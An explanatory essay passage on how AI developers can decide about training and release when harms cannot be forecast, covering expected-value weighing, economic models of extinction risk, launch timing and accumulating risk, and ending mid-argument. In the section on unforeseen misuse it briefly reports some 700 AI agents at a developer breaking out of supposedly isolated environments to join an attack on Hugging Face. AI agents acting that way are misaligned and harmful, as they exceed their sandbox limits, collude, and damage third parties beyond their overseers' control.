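# How AI developers should decide when harms cannot be forecast

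## The choices developers face and what deep uncertainty is

AI developers are the companies that train large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot. They regularly have to make decisions about a system before anyone knows what its effects will be. The same model may help a laboratory find a drug and help a criminal write malware, and the developer can rarely quantify either effect reliably. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have studied such decisions for about a century, mostly in other fields, and have proposed several ways to make them. A developer can weigh expected harms against expected benefits by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It can also follow a precautionary principle, keep a safety margin, or commit to rules in advance. How well each of these methods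 works depends on what the developer can know.

### What developers decide

A developer first decides whether to start a training run, the long and costly computation that produces a model, and under what conditions to run it. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet because of "significant risks". Once a model exists, the developer chooses whether its own staff may use it, often as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It can offer the model as a service on its own computers, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. It can also restrict access to selected customers, hold the model back, or stop the work that would lead to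 a stronger successor.

Executives and boards make most of these decisions. Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks, but they wrote these policies themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who should deal with the risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed.

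Some decisions are much harder to reverse than others. A company can quickly withdraw a hosted service, though it cannot undo what customers have already done with it. Nobody can recall published weights, and this matters more as open models approach the strongest closed ones. When Moonshot promised to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, only one model placed above it in the ranking that AI Forecast Ledger reported.

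Keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee control either. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that developers should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If another state stole them, he argues, the developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Holding a model back is also only partly reversible, because the company can release it a month later but cannot recover whatever good it would have done in that month.

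### Criteria and procedures

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their consequences are. It seems to imply that a developer should simply choose the option with the best consequences. That instruction seems useless, since nobody can work out everything that will follow from releasing a model. Critics have long made this objection to utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, because nobody can calculate all the consequences of an ordinary act either.

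The philosopher R. Eugene Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that such critics confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone consults it when choosing. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives an example from investing. Total return determines how good an investment is, but an investor who cares only about total return may do better to buy an index fund than to hunt for the shares that will return the most.

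The classic utilitarians had already made a similar point. Jeremy Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement. Calculating can even be wrong by a consequentialist criterion, if the people who calculate make errors bad enough to leave everyone worse off. This involves no contradiction, though some opponents think it makes the theory self-refuting, because a standard for judging choices need not be the method for making them. Others complain that the standard is useless if nobody consults it when choosing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can still use it to compare decision procedures and revise them with experience.

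Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best foreseeable or expected consequences, rather than the best actual ones. On this view, a careful developer has not acted wrongly just because a freak accident causes harm. But the developer still needs a way to form the expectation, and to decide what to do when the evidence does not support one.

Bales's distinction protects the theory but gives little help to a company with a finished model and a release date, which needs a procedure for deciding what to do. The company could believe that the right choice is the one with the best consequences and still decide by precaution or a fixed rule, because it expects to calculate those consequences badly. A company that rejects consequentialism and thinks that rights or promises matter in themselves also has to deal with consequences it cannot foresee. So the choice between weighing,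 precaution, margins and rules is mostly a choice between procedures, and people can argue about it without first agreeing on which moral theory is true.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) explains that a person decides under risk when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in roulette, and under uncertainty when those probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

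In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, another economist, described an urn that shows why the difference matters to people. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
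| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C, each time taking the bet whose chance of winning they know. Yet no single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who wants the money and prefers A to B must think red more likely than black, so P(red) > P(black). Someone who prefers D to C must think that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). P(yellow) cancels out, leaving P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. Some theorists call this pattern a mistake, while others consider it a reasonable response to evidence that permits more than one assignment of probabilities.

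The player in the urn example still knows the colours, the stakes and how the draw works. Analysts who plan a region's water supply over several decades often lack comparable knowledge. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation had such long-range policy in mind when they defined deep uncertainty in 2003. They defined it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. The literature on decision making under deep uncertainty still uses this definition. Nordström uses "great uncertainty" for a related idea, in which decision-makers may also lack a list of the possible outcomes or of their own options.

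Here, deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model linking acts to outcomes, or the list of possible outcomes. This definition leaves out disagreement about values, which raises problems of its own.

A slightly different urn can illustrate each of these three gaps in knowledge. If the player knows that the ball may be black but not how often, she lacks a probability. If she does not know whether someone adds black balls after each win, she lacks a causal model. If the urn also holds a green ball that nobody mentioned, her list of outcomes is incomplete. Repeated draws would help her estimate the proportion of black balls, but they could badly mislead her if she had the mechanism wrong, and she would not learn of the green ball until she drew it. Nordström, using a typology from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, makes the related point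 that more information may remove uncertainty about the facts but not necessarily about what is possible.

### Why the developer's case is deeply uncertain

Informed people disagree widely about the probability of severe harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists, whom it chose because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups were this far apart even after giving the question serious thought, though because of how they were chosen, their estimates do not show how opinion divides across the field.

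Forecasts differ almost as much for nearer dates. Saeri and colleagues ran their survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

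Much of that gap comes from the definitions. The Delphi study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, while one of the tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. A developer that wants a probability for its own decision would first have to identify which of these questions resembles its own, and none of them is about the release of a particular model.

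Consulting more experts helps only up to a point. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own stated uncertainty. A developer that could identify the best expert on the panel would still have to deal with that expert's uncertainty.

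Forecasts of AI timelines have the same spread. In spring 2026, members of this panel forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a comparable cost (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

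Half a year later, the guests on Patel's podcast were talking about months. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, though Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, points out that he stressed how uncertain such dates are. Early in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. These people were not all forecasting the same thing, and the panel answered before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind. But a developer planning a two-year research programme in 2026 could have found a respectable source for almost any date.

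Some of these numbers reflect a dispute about whether AI could improve itself quickly with a fixed stock of computing power and data. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They consider a loop in which better models use the same stock more efficiently to do AI research, and the research yields still better models, through many orders of magnitude before the loop stops. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not within about three years. Erdil gives it a 10 to 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

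METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had described much the same split when it began a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Some observers expected the automation of AI research to transform the economy, and others doubted the effect would be so large. Better measurements of today's models may not settle this, because the two sides can accept every measurement and still disagree about what will follow. A developer's decision about whether to train a successor may depend entirely on which side is right.

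Developers also face outcomes that nobody has written down. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Anticipating misuse is difficult partly because a model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions that users later give it. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, most of them running an unreleased model and all of them in supposedly separate computing environments, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A risk assessment that assumed the agents were isolated would not have included a joint attack, and withholding the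 model from the public would not have prevented the attack.

### How well forecasters have done

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Progress on the four tests has common causes, so the result is closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

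More recent forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In 2025, the median expert on the panel of Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Patel recounts that by the autumn of 2026 an AI system had solved one in 88 hours. This does not show that the 60% forecast was wrong, but the solution came about one year into a fifteen-year forecast period.

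Another example is a forecast of the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours.

Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly AI would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026, four of the five with a settled result had failed, including the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five prominent predictions are a poor sample, but they are enough to show that developers cannot correct expert forecasts simply by assuming that everything will come sooner.

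The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. People who worry a great deal about AI had predicted the near future about as well as people who worry very little. The tournament therefore does not support adopting the most accurate forecasters' view of the long-run danger.

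Some things are easier to forecast. In the same tournament, a simple rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as the individual participants, and the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which makes simple rules look more accurate. Still, a developer that plots its models' test scores over the past two years has a usable guide to the next few months. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers compared forecasts on about one million settled questions from four platforms with the outcomes. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates across 12 domains but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

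Nordström writes that engineers can often foresee how a technology will develop, but that its interaction with society is much harder to predict; the telephone and the internet both had effects that nobody foresaw. A developer can say with some confidence that its next model will write better code than the last. It can't say with the same confidence how many more computer break-ins will follow, or how many more flaws defenders will repair first. The depth of the uncertainty also varies from one decision to another. A small update to a model that millions of people have used for a year comes close to what Knight called risk, because the company has a long record of what goes wrong. It has no such record for a first training run at a new scale.

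## Weighing expected harms against expected benefits

A developer that decides by expected value first lists its options, such as releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to selected customers or holding it back. For each option it lists the possible outcomes, gives each outcome a value on one common scale, and estimates how probable the outcome is if it takes that option. It then multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. For an option a with possible outcomes s, the total is

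EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

Harms enter the sum as negative values. An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and may not match any of them. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, although the buyer will receive either $500 or nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and tested it for dangerous abilities. The developer puts the chance that the tests missed a danger at p. The values below are illustrative.

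| Option | Value if the tests are right | Value if the tests missed a danger | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −1,000 | 100 − 1,100p |
| Restricted release | +60 | −50 | 60 − 110p |
| Holding the model back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of full release is 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, or 100 − 1,100p, and that of restricted release is 60 × (1 − p) − 50 × p, or 60 − 110p. The two are equal at p = 40/990, or about 4%. Restricted release falls to 0, the value of holding, at p = 60/110, or about 55%. So full release is best below about 4%, restricted release is best between about 4% and 55%, and holding is best above that. At p = 2%, full release is worth 78 and restricted release 57.8. At p = 10%, full release is worth −10 and restricted release 49.

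The developer can use this table without a precise probability. If it knows only that p is between 5% and 50%, it should choose restricted release. But the answer depends as much on the values assigned to the outcomes as on p. If the harm from a missed danger after full release were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the first break-even point would fall from 4% to 0.4%, and few developers could tell a 0.4% chance of a missed danger from a 4% chance.

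The same arithmetic can be used to value better information. Suppose that p is 10% and the developer could run one more test that would certainly reveal any danger. It would then release the model fully in the 90% of cases where it is safe and hold it back otherwise, for an expected value of 90. Without the test, its best option is worth 49. The test is therefore worth running if the delay and expense reduce the expected value by less than 41. At p = 2%, a perfect test is worth only 20, because the developer would usually have released the model safely anyway. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less than these figures.

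### The case for weighing

The procedure counts the benefits that a developer gives up by waiting. Holding the model back has a value of zero in the example, but at p = 2% it means giving up an expected gain of 78. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths. A developer that considered only the harm its models could do would leave those people out of its decision.

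Weighing also makes trade-offs explicit, so that outsiders can dispute them. An estimate of 3% is easier to challenge than a statement that the risk is acceptable. Some of the developers' harshest critics want this explicitness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers superintelligence likely to end in disaster. In a paper it published, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a developer should estimate the total risk of its approach and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They reviewed the policies that five companies had published by March 2025 and found that none described a process for producing probabilities. They want the companies to publish numbers even when the numbers are guesses, as NASA often does for the chance of a catastrophic failure.

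The third argument is mathematical. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions chooses as if she were maximising an expected value. She must be able to rank any two gambles (completeness), and her rankings must never run in a circle (transitivity). A small enough chance of another outcome, however good or bad, must not reverse her preference between two gambles (continuity). Adding the same chance of the same outcome to both gambles must not change which one she prefers (independence). In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities aren't given, by deriving both the probabilities and the values from a person's choices.

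A developer that breaks these conditions can lose money. If it preferred full release to restricted release, restricted release to holding, and holding to full release, it would pay a little each time to swap an option for the one it prefers, and end up where it started, but poorer. The theorems give limited help, though, because they show only that consistent preferences fit some set of probabilities and values. Two developers can both be consistent while one releases everything and the other releases nothing. Most people who bet on Ellsberg's urn break one of Savage's conditions. Completeness is also a lot to demand of a developer facing deep uncertainty, because it may have no view on which of two options is better.

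### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have used this procedure to ask how much risk society should accept from advanced AI as a whole. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), consumption per person grows by 10% a year for as long as society runs the AI, and each year carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% risk of extinction therefore costs each person about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so a planner who maximises expected welfare would run the AI. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12% and the planner would never start.

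As people grow richer, each extra dollar benefits them less and they value their lives at more dollars, so at some point the planner would stop running the AI. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the planner would run the AI for 40 years. By then people would consume 55 times as much, and the total chance of extinction would have reached 33%. When Jones changes only γ, setting it to 2, welfare approaches a ceiling however much people consume. The planner would then stop after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%.

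In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, instead of one every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for different benefits.

| γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
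|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Medicine that halves the death rate and a catastrophe that kills everyone both change people's chances of staying alive, and the gain from the medicine does not shrink as people grow richer.

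Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones lowered the discount rate, the rate at which benefits lose value the later they arrive. If AI did not change mortality, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there was more future to lose. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

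The planner in these models can choose whether to use the AI, but cannot pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) adds that option. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of national output every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. In an earlier draft, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes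 in general.

### How fast to adopt

Society can also adopt a technology gradually and learn about its dangers along the way. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

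In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will prove disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and each would suffer damage worth one to five times its output. Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

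If the new technology improves 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also places more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years of delay loses relatively little of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the gains. The model's planner is risk-neutral and waits only because some mistakes are permanent. The model works only while the new technology's growth rate is below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it cannot cover the 10% growth that Jones considers.

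The slow pace also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people discover its flaws mainly by using it, waiting teaches them less and small experiments become more attractive. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that scaling up cannot be reversed. They prove that when a regulator does not know how a firm learns or how much it cares about harm to others, the best guarantee for society comes from a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A firm that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does no harm by doing so, because it can still stop if bad news comes.

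Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, suppose the developer receives all the benefits but bears a tenth of the losses. It then loses 100 from a missed danger after full release and 5 after restricted release, so full release is worth 100 − 200p to the developer and restricted release 60 − 65p. The developer prefers full release until p reaches about 30%, whereas the public would want full release to stop at 4%, even if both agreed on every probability. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that vary by sector, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a track record. Gans, who also studies how society learns about harms, finds that making firms liable for harms after they occur often works better than restricting firms in advance.

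### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people who are alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

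A developer could also wait until safety research has reduced the risk. Waiting costs lives, since people with 40 years left on average face a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Bostrom writes m₀ for this death rate, m₁ for the much lower rate after a successful launch, p₀ for the risk today and r for the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

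or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. Rearranging it shows that the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), wherever it started.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
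| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. When safety work progresses slowly, waiting loses many more lives than it saves, so the best choice in this model is to accept a very high risk. Discounting future years can reverse this. If safety work makes no progress and the risk is 50%, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once, but with a 3% discount rate it is never to launch.

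In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. Under that assumption, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If researchers can also test the system as they work on it, the best plan has no fixed launch date, and the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy on this basis, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful countries.

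People who care about future generations would weigh the delay differently, because a few more years matter little compared with the survival of humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of superintelligence against the other threats to humanity that build up during a delay. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to take, and notes that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

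Bostrom notes in a footnote that x in his sum can stand for the share of the population that dies, as well as the chance that everyone dies. By that sum, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would be acceptable if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would refuse that trade. Jones acknowledges that his planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity like a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people feel the two are different. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

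The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from about 2% to 97% because they make different assumptions about what AI would provide and to whom. None of them estimates how dangerous AI is. Jones's planner accepts little risk in exchange for more consumption but a lot in exchange for longer lives, and Bostrom assumes very much longer lives. A developer that cites such a model to support a release is mostly telling its critics how large it expects the benefits to be.

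### Extreme outcomes can dominate the sum

A very unlikely outcome can determine the result of the calculation if it is bad enough. Suppose that each step up in severity makes a catastrophe ten times worse but only five times less likely. Each step then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that two assumptions can together make the expected loss from climate change infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. The first is that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse, because people have too little data to rule it out. The second, found in many standard economic models, is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. An infinite expected loss implies that society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman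 did not recommend this. He concluded that the answer depends on how the analyst limits the worst loss, and that readers of an ordinary cost-benefit study can miss this choice because the numbers look precise.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which probabilities fall slowly enough and welfare falls steeply enough as outcomes worsen. An analyst can also avoid the problem by limiting the size of the loss, as Jones does by giving extinction a welfare of zero and a year of life a finite value. The result then depends heavily on the limit and on the probability of reaching it. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds human extinction to its list of outcomes, with a value of −100 million. If the chance is one in a million, extinction lowers the value of full release by 100, which is all the release is worth when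 everything goes well. If the chance is one in a billion, it lowers the value by 0.1. Developers have no test today that could distinguish between these two probabilities.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the problem with OpenAI's GPT-5, which the company was about to release. If the release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 people on average, which seems far too many for one product. If the sum also included the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, the average would be 10 billion deaths. Häggström thinks a developer must take the first figure very seriously, but he will not condemn the release on that basis alone. He compares such sums to Pascal's wager, the argument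 that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The same reasoning could justify almost any danger if someone claimed a one-in-a-million chance that AI would bring an astronomically good future.

A developer could ignore probabilities below some threshold. It would then have to explain why the threshold lies where it does, and why it may ignore a large risk after dividing it into many small ones. It could instead limit how much any outcome can count. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) show that no approach avoids every problem, because any theory sometimes requires giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, sometimes requires refusing an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk, or ranks options in a circle.

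This dispute may matter less for AI than it seems to. Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 1,200 times as high as one in a million, and Häggström thinks that current risk levels are well into double-digit percentages. These figures concern AI as a whole and not a single release, but they are high enough to worry about without an unusual theory of tiny probabilities. The objection is much stronger against a developer that divides the danger among its products until each share looks negligible.

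### The chosen option tends to look too good

James Smith and Robert Winkler described another problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even when an analyst's estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Suppose that three options are equally good, and that the analyst estimates the value of each with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, it will look about 0.85 better than it is, on average, because the highest of three estimates is usually too high. With ten options, the average gap is about 1.5.

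This problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In the worked example, an error of one percentage point in p changes the value of full release by 11 but that of restricted release by only 1.1. Full release will therefore look best in many cases where the developer has underestimated p.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before the analysis, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the developer would have expected a typical release to have a value of about zero. At p = 2%, it might give half weight to its estimate for full release and nine tenths to its estimate for restricted release. The value of full release then falls from 78 to 39 and that of restricted release from 57.8 to 52, so restricted release becomes the better choice. This method works well when an analyst has a long record of similar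 decisions, as an oil company has for its wells. A developer training at a new scale has no such record, so it would have to guess the weights as well.

All of this assumes that the analyst wants an accurate answer. A company that will lose revenue by holding a model back has reasons to prefer a low estimate of the risk. Collman and colleagues argue that these companies are under strong pressure not to produce an honest estimate of the total risk, because it would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist. They present this as a suspicion about motives and do not prove it. But even a small bias can change the decision. If the true value of p is 6% and the developer persuades itself that it is 3%, it will choose full release, even though restricted release is worth more at 6% (53.4 against 34). Anthropic at least records such judgements in its risk-benefit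 determinations, though a developer writing its own determination has the same incentives. Outside estimators would help with the bias but would still be subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Small risks accumulate

A risk that seems acceptable for one release may not be acceptable for a long series of them. Häggström warns that someone who would accept a 2% chance of extinction from GPT-5 would presumably accept the same from GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude and Gemini. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% after 35 releases. A personal limit on acceptable risk, such as the figure he calls the Faust parameter, therefore means little unless it applies to a stated period or number of systems.

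A low monthly limit on risk can still allow a high total. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a proposal to cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe at about 1% a month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. In Gan's scenario, development may take 30 months, and a company that stayed at a 1% cap for that long would reach about 26%. Gan also separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of keeping a model in use, which grows every month. A developer that assesses risk only at release would miss the danger from continued use.

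The expected benefits of a series accumulate too. In the worked example, 35 full releases at p = 2% have an expected value of 35 × 78, or 2,730. If the first missed danger also made every later release impossible, the expected total would still be about 1,980. A defender of expected value can therefore argue that the developer should keep releasing, provided that −1,000 is an accurate value for the disaster. Someone who finds this absurd probably has a worse disaster in mind, one that destroys much more than a product line. The procedure can account for such a disaster if the developer evaluates the whole series as one option and includes everything a catastrophe would destroy in that option's value.

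Independence is also a strong assumption. The 2% might be the chance that the developer's testing method has one basic flaw that affects every model equally. The total risk of 35 releases would then stay close to 2%, and each safe release would be some evidence that the flaw does not exist, much as quiet years are in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But each new model can also do things that no earlier model could, and the developer can learn little about those from a good record with weaker systems. The real total probably lies between 2% and the figure that assumes independence, and outsiders cannot work it out if the developer reports only the risk of its latest model.

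In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. One slower plan that puts safety research first lowers this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost value separately instead of combining them into one sum, and leaves readers to decide whether the trade is worth making. The figures rest on other people's guesses about how productive safety research will be, which nobody has measured.

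Even a developer that carefully adds up its own risks may leave out its competitors' risks. If five companies each make seven releases, and each release carries an independent 2% risk, each company will calculate a total risk of about 13%, while the public faces a total risk of just over 50%.

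## Cluelessness about long-run consequences

The worked example gave each option only two possible outcomes. A real release keeps having effects long after the developer stops measuring them. It changes which companies grow, which laws governments pass and which people meet, and each of these changes has further effects, perhaps for centuries. If all these effects count, the outcomes in the table may be a very small part of the total. The developer may then face cluelessness, which means having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative.

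### The objection to consequentialism

The philosopher James Lenman turned cluelessness into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to consequentialism, all of an act's consequences count, however late or unexpected they are.
2. For most acts, the consequences that nobody can foresee are together far larger than the foreseeable ones.
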